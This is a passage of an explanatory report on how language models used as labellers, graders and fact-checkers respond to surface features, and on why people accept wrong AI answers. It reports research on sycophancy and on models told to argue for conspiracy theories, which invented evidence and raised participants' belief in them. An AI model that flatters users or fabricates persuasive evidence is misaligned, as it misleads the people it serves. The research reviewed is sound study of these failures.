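A carefully written prompt therefore offers little protection against accidental errors, while human labels offer more. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But such a small sample also misses many real differences. Statistical corrections for combined labels reduced false positives to the expected level but raised misses by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of error was still about 20%.

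Researchers often skip validation. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models. Of the 85 that recommended this use, at least in some conditions, 48 did not address validating the model.

Surface features could explain some of the wrong conclusions. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a certain word, such as "Trump", with texts that did not. If a model responded to the word itself, it would create a false difference, as happened with the dialect words. But the many missed differences look more like the result of scattered errors. One could test this by adding or removing the word while keeping the rest of each text the same, as in the experiment with politicians' names.

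### Grading answers

Developers also use models to score answers or choose the better of two. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared model graders with people on questions about global health. It reports *odds ratios*, where 1 means that a model tends to give scores as high as the human evaluators do. The odds ratio was 0.33 for GPT-5 and 5.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So if people gave an answer at least a certain score half the time, GPT-5 would do so about 25% of the time and Gemini about 85%. Claude was closest to the human evaluators at 0.88, though the estimate was too uncertain to show that they were equivalent. Combining several graders into a jury brought only small gains.

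The cause of these differences is unknown and may not be a surface feature. A grader that is equally harsh on all answers still ranks them correctly. Its harshness causes harm when a system must reach a fixed score to pass, or when someone compares scores from different graders.

Order, length and style are more worrying because they can favour one answer over another. An experimenter can measure the effect of order by showing a grader the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader compares 100 pairs of answers from two models this way. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs (35 for each model), whichever answer comes first in 25 and whichever comes last in 5. If a developer always puts its own model's answer first, that model wins 35 + 25 = 60 of the 100 comparisons, although the two models are equally good.

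Order and length could also affect models used as graders. In the multiple-choice tests described earlier, reordering the options changed some models' answers, and lengthening wrong options made models choose them more often. These biases could be larger or smaller in graders, because a grader has more text to judge than a model choosing between short options.

Length bias is harder to test than order bias because a longer answer may also be better. An experimenter has to add words without adding useful content. If the grader still prefers the longer version, it is responding to length. Style raises the same difficulty, because clear headings or a confident tone can make an answer more useful without making it more accurate.

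The stated source of a text can also affect its grade. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models make 192,000 assessments of 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The stated source systematically biased the models' ratings. A source can be good evidence for deciding whether to believe a claim, but it should not matter when grading how well a text argues its case.

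### Loaded words in fact-checking

Word choice can also change a model's verdict on whether a claim is true. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) replaced one word in each of a set of German claims with a milder or more loaded one, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Annotators examined 3,677 pairs and kept the 930 in which they thought both versions stated the same fact. They also marked whether the new word moved the claim to the political left or right, and whether either word was judgmental, such as "Dreckschleudern" ("dirt slingers") for coal power plants.

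Six models then rated each version as true or false three times. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of judgmental words from that of political leaning, controlling for the model's rating of the original claim and whether that claim was true. They repeated the analysis for social topics, economic topics and both together, and with a prompt that asked for an objective evaluation. This gave 33 usable tests of each effect, because one model rarely gave a valid answer to the objective prompt.

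Judgmental words had a significant effect in 32 of the 33 tests and made models more likely to call a claim false. Political leaning had a significant effect in only six, and its direction varied. With the simple prompt, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would call a claim true fell by about 20% when the claim moved one step to the right politically. With the prompt asking for objectivity, the same step raised the odds by about 34% for economic claims. That prompt did not remove the effect of judgmental words either. Judgmental words therefore mattered more than political leaning in these tests, whereas political leaning was the more prominent feature for the truth-seeking methods tested on PolitiFact statements.

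Jakob and colleagues suggest that emotionally loaded words are less common in factually reliable texts. A model could then learn to treat such words as a sign of falsehood, much as the model in the worked example treated official wording as a sign of truth. It would reject accurate claims by angry people and might accept false claims written in neutral language.

But some of the loaded words may have changed the meaning. The annotation rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as stating the same fact, although "puppet" adds the accusation that someone else controls it. A model that rejects the second version may do so because of the accusation rather than the tone. The annotators also often disagreed about political leaning, with an agreement score of 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because the labels are so noisy, the comparison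 probably understates any real effect of leaning.

The models also differed greatly in how readily they rated claims as true. About 62% of the original claims were true, but across all the original claims, GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 0.76, where 1 means always true, and o4-mini gave 0.27. o4-mini also failed to give a valid answer to more than a fifth of the prompts. The choice of model could therefore affect the result of a fact-check more than the claim's wording does.

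### Rating news sources

Fact-checkers judge sources as well as claims. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites on criteria such as accuracy and transparency. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also labelled about a third of the reliable sites unreliable.

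The models did nearly as well when they saw only a site's address and not its homepage. Without the homepage, Gemini's *F1 score* fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The F1 score combines how many sites of a given kind a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. The models had evidently learned something about the sites in training, as in the image tests where models answered without the image.

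Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the question being asked. NewsGuard rates a site's general record, and the site's reputation is better evidence of that than one day's headlines. A well-informed person could also rate many newspapers by name. But relying on reputation would fail for a new site that has none, or for a once-reliable paper that has changed owners and declined. The test also can't show that the models ignored the homepage when they had it, and Gemini, at least, did better with it.

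Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models were more likely to rate right-leaning ones "unreliable". Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training data, so models may reject ordinary conservative journalism that uses some of the same vocabulary. They do not think the pattern shows partisan preference. The keywords the models gave as reasons fit this explanation, since "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were common for unreliable sites and "local news" for reliable ones. But the stated reasons may differ from what produced the ratings. Nobody tested the explanation by changing a homepage's vocabulary while keeping its reporting the same, so it is still a hypothesis.

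Fifty participants and a group of Gemini agents also followed the same procedure: they chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian sites that both could assess, the agents recognised all the unreliable sites but struggled with the reliable ones, rejecting 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. But the people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, so an agent's disagreement with them is weak evidence that the agent was wrong.

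People and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. After that, people gave more weight to professional writing and manipulative language, while the agents gave more weight to transparency about ownership, which is closer to what professional fact-checkers look for. This suggests that people relied more on surface features than the agents did. However, the agents may not have applied this criterion well, and Loru and colleagues argue that their preference for it reflects patterns from training.

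### "Epistemia" and its critics

Loru and colleagues use the word *epistemia* for "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". A reader experiences it when a fluent verdict on a newspaper makes it seem that someone has examined the newspaper. The idea is close to that of a truth machine, but it concerns how an answer was produced more than whether it is right.

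Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea into seven differences between human and machine judgement, including experience of the world, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own uncertainty. They argue that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence is appropriate. If so, no measurement of accuracy could confirm or refute it, because whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether anyone has justified it.

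In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi makes the stronger claims that a model can't tell when it has made something up, because "it cannot represent truth in the first place", and that it can't check its output against the world. The experiment with news sites does not establish this, since it tested verdicts and explanations. Evidence from probes suggests otherwise, at least for simple statements, because a model's activations often distinguish true statements from false ones. A chatbot that can search the web or run a calculation can also check some of its output, although it may do so badly.

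In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. They argue that it compares a person supported by colleagues, instruments and institutions with a model without its search tools, users or surrounding organisation. Much of the difference then comes from this setup. People also reason from correlations and misjudge their own certainty. Human knowledge is often reliable because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch such mistakes.

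Telescopes do not perceive and databases do not remember as people do, but both contribute to knowledge when people control how they are used. Cabitza and Colombo therefore argue that the important questions about a language model are which task people have given it, and who checks and is responsible for the result.

The news experiment supports them in one respect, since individual participants did poorly while the standard that everyone trusted came from experts with a shared procedure. But their argument is less reassuring when the checking is missing, as it was in many of the text-labelling papers that Baumann and colleagues reviewed. The result then depends on the model's tendencies, and it matters greatly whether these include reacting to dialect or loaded words.

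### Agreement with the user

The person who asks for a verdict can also influence it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to favour answers that agree with the user's stated or implied opinion. When a model is asked whether a claim is true, the user's opinion is a surface feature, though it often matches the right answer because people are often right.

Suppose a user has opinions about 100 claims and is right about 80 of them. One model always agrees with the user, while another judges the claims independently and is also right 80% of the time.

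| | Always agrees | Judges independently |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| User's 20 errors that the model contradicts | 0 | 16 |
| User's 80 right opinions that the model contradicts | 0 | 16 |
| User is right when the model agrees | 80% | 94% |

The models are equally accurate, and the first would probably be more pleasant to use, but its agreement gives the user no information. The second model's agreement is evidence, and its disagreements identify 32 claims that deserve another look.

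Researchers measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with no opinion included, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The hint experiments described earlier are similar, but the opinion in them came from a professor. An ordinary user's opinion might have less influence, or more if the model's training rewarded it for pleasing users.

Leading questions can have a similar effect without stating an opinion, as when Mehta's models reported hints that were not there. A question can also assume something false, such as asking why a minister resigned when the minister is still in office. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often failed to recognise such assumptions in political questions. An analyst who asks a model why complaints rose in March may get a list of plausible reasons even if complaints fell.

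## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

A model's wrong answer usually does harm only if someone accepts it. An AI system's answer can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

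The table doesn't show whether the user ends up with the right answer, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

### When it makes sense to defer

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A user knows the answers to 400 of them and guesses the other 600, so the user alone would get 400 + 300 = 700 right.

| Strategy | Right answers |
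|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 700 |
| Accept every AI answer | 900 |
| Use own knowledge for the 400 and accept the AI's answers for the rest | 940 |

Accepting every answer is much better than ignoring the AI. But if the AI's 100 errors are spread evenly, 40 of them fall on questions the user could have answered alone, and a user who always defers gets those wrong. The other 60 also count as overreliance, although the user could not have caught them without another source of information. So when people accept wrong answers in an experiment, that doesn't prove they were careless. It helps to know how they would have done alone and whether they could have recognised the errors.

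### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem. They tested for cognitive surrender with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

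In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence than the 79.8% figure, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

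About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so people who had access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. Access helped on average because the chatbot's right answers raised accuracy more than its wrong answers lowered it. But access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

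In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. So they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of all answers.

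But they had also become better at the puzzles themselves. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the payments and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%, a larger gain than on puzzles with wrong advice (from 30.7% to 45.5%). The accuracy gap between puzzles with right and wrong advice shrank only slightly, from about 38 percentage points to 36. Since the same group got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered.

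Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of the 73.2% as surrender. They infer this from the answers people gave, but someone who thinks hard and still concludes that the ball costs 10 cents has not surrendered. Differences between people are better evidence for their account. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

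### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people were right or wrong, but a person who is unsure can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in online text, and the model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

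| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| AI answer shown automatically, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people with the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI's wrong answers must therefore have replaced some that people would have got right on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

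Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that. If they had found chatbots reliable on other questions, it was reasonable to treat the answer as some evidence, which gave them less reason to say "I don't know". The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The results are stronger evidence that people can't tell which questions a chatbot is unreliable on.

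Financial incentives helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without the AI were right 33% of the time and declined 21% of the time, so on average they would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions. People with the AI were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, for an average loss of about 38 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, so people answered too readily even without the AI.

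The AI reduced the share of declined answers by a similar amount whether or not money was at stake. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often, but less so when they had the AI, and they did not find this. With money at stake, people did ask for advice less often, down from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. Accuracy among people with the AI also rose, but it stayed far below that of people without it.

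### Length and a friendly tone

People often have only the answer itself to judge by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares a model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, with the confidence of people who read its explanation. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the model's confidence and the readers' confidence match actual accuracy, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

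In one study, 301 participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They tended to overestimate it. A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The overestimate arose partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%, while someone used to a chatbot's performance on easier questions would expect more. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because that effect comes from comparing explanations of different lengths.

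Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, for instance by opening with an expression of doubt when confidence was low. This is a promising remedy for answers the model is unsure about, but it would do little for errors like those in the experiment with invented people and surnames, where a learned correlation made the model confident in its wrong answers too.

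A conversational tone can have a similar effect to length. In the Penn State experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and got back false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in a more or less conversational style. People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement, which would mean that the friendly style removed a reason for doubt without adding any evidence.

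The experiment also compared four conditions: no verification, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the information, and a button that people had to click before going on. McVerry reports that only people who clicked a button trusted the system less, and that nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. Doubtful people are probably more likely to click an optional button, which could explain part of the lower trust in that group but not in the group that had to click. With eight groups averaging about 60 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the warning icon.

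Some features that affect readers are real signs of error. Q. Vera Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky asked people to think aloud while they used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations, sources and inconsistencies within the explanations all affected how much people relied on the answers. An inconsistency is a real sign of error, and readers can notice it without knowing the subject.

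### Plausible evidence for false claims

A detailed argument can persuade people even when much of the detail is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it. An automatic fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

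| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were free to lie or invent evidence, except in the third row. On average, arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from them.

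The instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief by about 60% but didn't significantly affect the model's ability to argue against the theories. Part of the reduction came from refusals. GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in those it often argued against it. When it did comply, its arguments were only 64% as effective as they were without the instruction. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose conversations were meant to raise it.

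Checking individual claims would not have been enough to protect the participants. When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, only 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8%, but participants' belief in the theories still rose. A model can select true facts and leave out the context that would change their meaning.

After the conversations, the researchers told people who had been misled what had happened, and a model corrected the false claims. The corrections lowered average belief to below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction. Costello and colleagues see the corrections as encouraging, and for these beliefs they were. But they could also mean that many people follow whichever detailed argument they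 heard last.

There were some signs that people are more careful than their average ratings suggest. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theories also had a much larger effect than arguments in favour on what they said they would share. The researchers deliberately set the models to mislead, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot does so. They are still relevant to accidental errors because false evidence in an answer can persuade people about as well as real evidence.

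### When the same feature misleads the model and the reader

Judging an answer by its length or tone is a shortcut, much like judging the 1,000 claims by their wording. Polished writing may well accompany accuracy in books and newspapers, because people who are careful with facts tend to write carefully too. The link is weaker for chatbots, because a model can write fluently about anything.

The harm is greatest when the reader and the model rely on the same feature. Suppose again that the AI answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the reader, working alone, answers 700 correctly. This time the reader has some impression of the answer to every question.

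| | Independent errors | The reader also makes all of the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that the reader would disagree with | 70 | 0 |
| AI is right when the reader agrees | 95% | 88% |
| AI is right when the reader disagrees | 79% | 100% |

When the errors are independent, the reader disagrees with 340 answers, of which 70 are AI errors. In the last column, rechecking the disagreements would find no AI errors. Agreement in that column slightly lowers the chance that the AI is right, from 90% overall to 88%.

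Shaw and Nave deliberately made the chatbot's wrong answer to their puzzles the one that people find tempting anyway, but there are reasons to expect the same thing elsewhere. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, length made readers more confident, and in the MedQA-MM audit it drew models towards wrong options. If the people who rate answers during training prefer long, confident or agreeable ones, training can teach the model to produce the features that readers mistake for accuracy.

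The user's own opinion can play the same role. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on human judgement and AI, argues that people often ask leading questions, get answers that fit what they already thought, and take them as independent confirmation. It calls the result *artificial confidence*. In mathematical models cited by the review, even a perfectly rational user of a sycophantic chatbot can become increasingly sure of something false, and a warning about the sycophancy doesn't prevent this. But chatbots can also change minds by disagreeing, as Costello and colleagues' models did when they lowered people's belief in theories those people had found partly credible.

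The parallel between models and people has limits. Many of the features that mislead models mean nothing to people, such as the marks that identify the clinic where someone took a knee X-ray. A doctor would not make the network's error there, and could catch it by examining the knee. A feature may also affect models and readers in opposite ways. For example, loaded words made fact-checking models more likely to reject a claim, but an angry reader might find the same words convincing. A direct test would be to give the same claims to models and people, vary one feature, and check whether their errors fall on the same claims.

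### Would more reliable chatbots solve the problem?

Deferring to chatbots would seldom do harm if they rarely made mistakes. Arvind Narayanan forecasts that chatbots could become a default source of facts, assuming that search and data tools will make them more accurate. According to Abu-Fadel's account of Narayanan's October 2026 talk at Northwestern University, Narayanan thinks his young children may never experience invented answers the way adults do now. He compares chatbots to Wikipedia, which many people once distrusted and now treat as an authority. In a 2026 Pew survey, 10% of Americans already used chatbots as a kind of "truth oracle".

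Narayanan expects "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, to move to chatbots. He leaves contested questions to people and doesn't think the shift is necessarily desirable. The film experiments give him some support. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but often answered the others correctly. Participants who deferred to one of these models would have done much better.

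Greater reliability also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Someone who checks ten answers will probably find an error if the system is right 90% of the time, but has only about a 10% chance of finding one if it is right 99% of the time. Most people who checked the more reliable system would find nothing wrong and could stop checking. That is reasonable on average, but they could then miss an error on the rare question where a mistake is costly.

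Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe a risk that would remain even if the answers were accurate. An *illusion of understanding* is a mistaken belief about how well one understands something. They discuss three:

- Scientists may think they understand an explanation more deeply than they do, because a tool they trust has supplied it.
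- They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They may think a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

Crockett and Messeri think better models can't remove these illusions, because the error is in what people believe about their own knowledge. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compares the danger to growing a single crop, which is efficient until one disease destroys the whole harvest. If many laboratories depend on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing their results will not reveal it. Neither researcher opposes using AI in science, and Crockett uses machine learning in her own research.

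Messeri and Crockett support this with earlier psychology rather than an experiment on scientists, so it is unclear how common the illusions are in laboratories. The jump in confidence in the puzzle and film experiments at least fits the first illusion. Messeri and Crockett's warning is also compatible with Narayanan's forecast. A voter who gets the right list of candidates loses little by not knowing how the chatbot found it, but a scientist who accepts a correct result without understanding it may not know where it stops applying or what to test next.

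Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to catch its errors. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI system. Their accuracy was 21% higher with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small, and boredom could account for some of the decline. If the effect is real, users may gradually lose the ability to correct a chatbot's errors while it appears to be helping them.

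## Checks that users can apply

Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to rate 200 political claims as true or false and wants to know how far to rely on its verdicts. Each prompt contains a claim, the speaker's party and an extract from a public record. In one prompt, a politician from Party A says that a city completed 4,000 homes last year, and the extract gives the figure as 4,012. The chatbot answers "true". It may have compared the two numbers, or it may rate most of Party A's claims as true. To find out, the analyst can change one part of the prompt at a time.

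| Change to the prompt | What a sound answer would do |
|---|---|
| "Party A" becomes "Party B" | Stay "true" |
| 4,012 becomes 2,600 | Change to "false" |
| The extract is missing | Point out that there is no evidence |
| The question becomes how many of the homes have gardens, which the extract does not cover | Point out that the extract does not give this |

### Changing a detail that should not matter

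The analyst picks 40 of the claims at random, changes only the speaker's party, and enters each version in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. Ten of the 40 verdicts flip. When the analyst reruns the 40 original prompts unchanged, two verdicts flip.

The rerun matters because chatbots' answers vary even when nothing has changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly chose the better of two answers, and their choices changed about 14% of the time even though the material stayed the same. At that rate, five or six of the analyst's 40 verdicts would flip on an unchanged rerun, and ten flips after a change of party could easily be chance. Specialised software needs a similar check. *SHORTKIT-ML* tested its shortcut detectors on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of them raised an alarm every time.

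Ten flips against two is harder to explain by chance. If the two verdicts that flipped on the rerun were also among the ten, eight claims flipped only when the party changed and none flipped only on the rerun. Chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 0.8% of the time. If the two were different claims, the split is ten to two, which chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

So the party probably affects some verdicts. The flip rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 40%, which means that changing the party on all 200 claims would flip somewhere between 28 and 80 verdicts, including some that would have flipped anyway. And since the number of homes a city built doesn't depend on who mentions it, one of the two verdicts in each flipped pair must be wrong. (This fails for claims such as "my party voted against the bill", where changing the party changes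 the meaning.)

When a verdict flips, the error may be in either the original or the altered version, so ten flips out of 40 don't mean that ten of the original verdicts are wrong. The 30 stable verdicts may also be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake whichever party is named. If all ten claims were rated "true" under Party A and "false" under Party B, identical claims would make Party A look 25 percentage points more truthful, and the analyst could not use the verdicts to compare the parties. If five flipped each way, the comparison might still be usable, but the individual verdicts would be unreliable.

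These flips also don't show why the model changed its answer. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an example from Germani and Spitale's experiment, in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The model may have been rating how well the statement fitted the speaker instead of whether it was right. An analyst can make this less likely by asking explicitly whether the claim matches the record.

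Telling a chatbot to ignore a party's name may not stop the name from affecting its answer. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) had four models label 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The models labeled each statement ten times with no party named and ten times with each of four party names. Compared with no party, the Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the name of the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely. An instruction to disregard party labels did not remove the effect. The two Llama models gave almost the same labels in all ten runs, so they would have seemed dependable to a user who only repeated the question.

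Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a phrase such as "a modern and objective immigration policy" could mean different things coming from different parties. For claims about completed homes, though, the party's name adds no information beyond what is in the record, so the best remedy is to delete the party from all 200 prompts and rate the claims again. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of work by its researchers Germani and Spitale, similarly recommends asking each question with and without the source.

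Comparing the two parties with each other is still worthwhile, because naming anyone can affect a model's judgment. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a model playing various Spanish voters judged posts by three party leaders, shown with different leaders' names or with no name. Adding a name generally lowered support for a post, though the name of the leader ideologically closest to the voter made little difference on most topics.

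The test takes 80 extra prompts, which a script can send in minutes, plus the time to check that each edit preserved the claim's meaning. The analyst can test other details the same way, such as the order of the answer options or of the parts of the prompt. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) found that both kinds of reordering changed models' labels, even for a model with 405 billion parameters. Each test covers only the detail that the analyst thought to change.

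### Changing or removing the evidence

A chatbot that answered "true" to every claim would pass the party test, so the analyst also needs to change something that should affect the verdict, such as the number of homes in the extract. If the verdict stays "true" when the figure drops to 2,600, the chatbot is not using the extract as intended. This test takes more work than changing the party, because someone has to write a believable alternative and work out the right answer to it. A chatbot that responds correctly to a large change in a number might still miss a subtler problem, such as the record counting homes started when the claim is about homes completed.

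Recent models do fairly well at this. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where German and Dutch parties stood on various issues, and supplied a passage that explained each party's position. In one version they replaced the passage with the position of an ideologically distant party. The models' average score in the German tests stayed within a percentage point of its normal 97%, so they mostly reported the position in front of them, even where it was not the party's real one. (The score also covers tone and expressed certainty, and three smaller models did the grading without human validation.)

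A user can test whether a chatbot needs the decisive evidence by deleting the extract that contains it, turning off web search and asking again. When Peters and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen nearly always acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but would then answer from memory. In the German tests, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

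An answer that stays the same when the user removes the document can still be right. The test shows only that the chatbot could produce the answer without the document. This matters most when the document is newer than the model's training data, because a party may have changed its policy since then, and a model that relies on its training data would report the old one.

The models handled unclear evidence worse than missing evidence. When Peters and colleagues rewrote the passages to be vague, the models failed to point out the problem in about four in ten responses. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first one's position, though not in the Dutch tests. An analyst with conflicting passages can reverse their order and check whether the model's verdict changes.

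As with the party test, a single changed answer may be random variation. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, which runs the prompt ten times in full and ten times with one segment removed. It uses only prompts for which at least seven of the ten full runs gave the same answer. If the chatbot rates a claim "true" in nine of ten runs with the extract and three of ten without it, removing the extract eliminates two-thirds of the "true" answers. This takes 20 runs per claim, so it makes sense for a few important claims or for someone who can automate it.

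### Asking what the material cannot answer

The question about gardens is a negative control, a question that should be unanswerable from the input. Other examples are asking a network to find beer drinkers from knee X-rays and asking a chatbot to describe a missing image. A chatbot that says how many homes have gardens has made the number up or taken it from outside the input. The test takes a minute, but passing it is only weak evidence that the chatbot sticks to the input, because a chatbot that admits it doesn't know about the gardens may still fill a less obvious gap.

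A second negative control can show whether deleting names from a claim hides which party made it. The analyst removes all names from 40 claims, 20 from each party, and asks the chatbot to guess which party made each one. About 20 right answers would be consistent with guessing. If 32 are right, the wording or subject of the claims still reveals the party, and the verdicts could still depend on it. However, a model that can recognise a party may not use that ability when it checks a number.

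### Hiding one's own opinion

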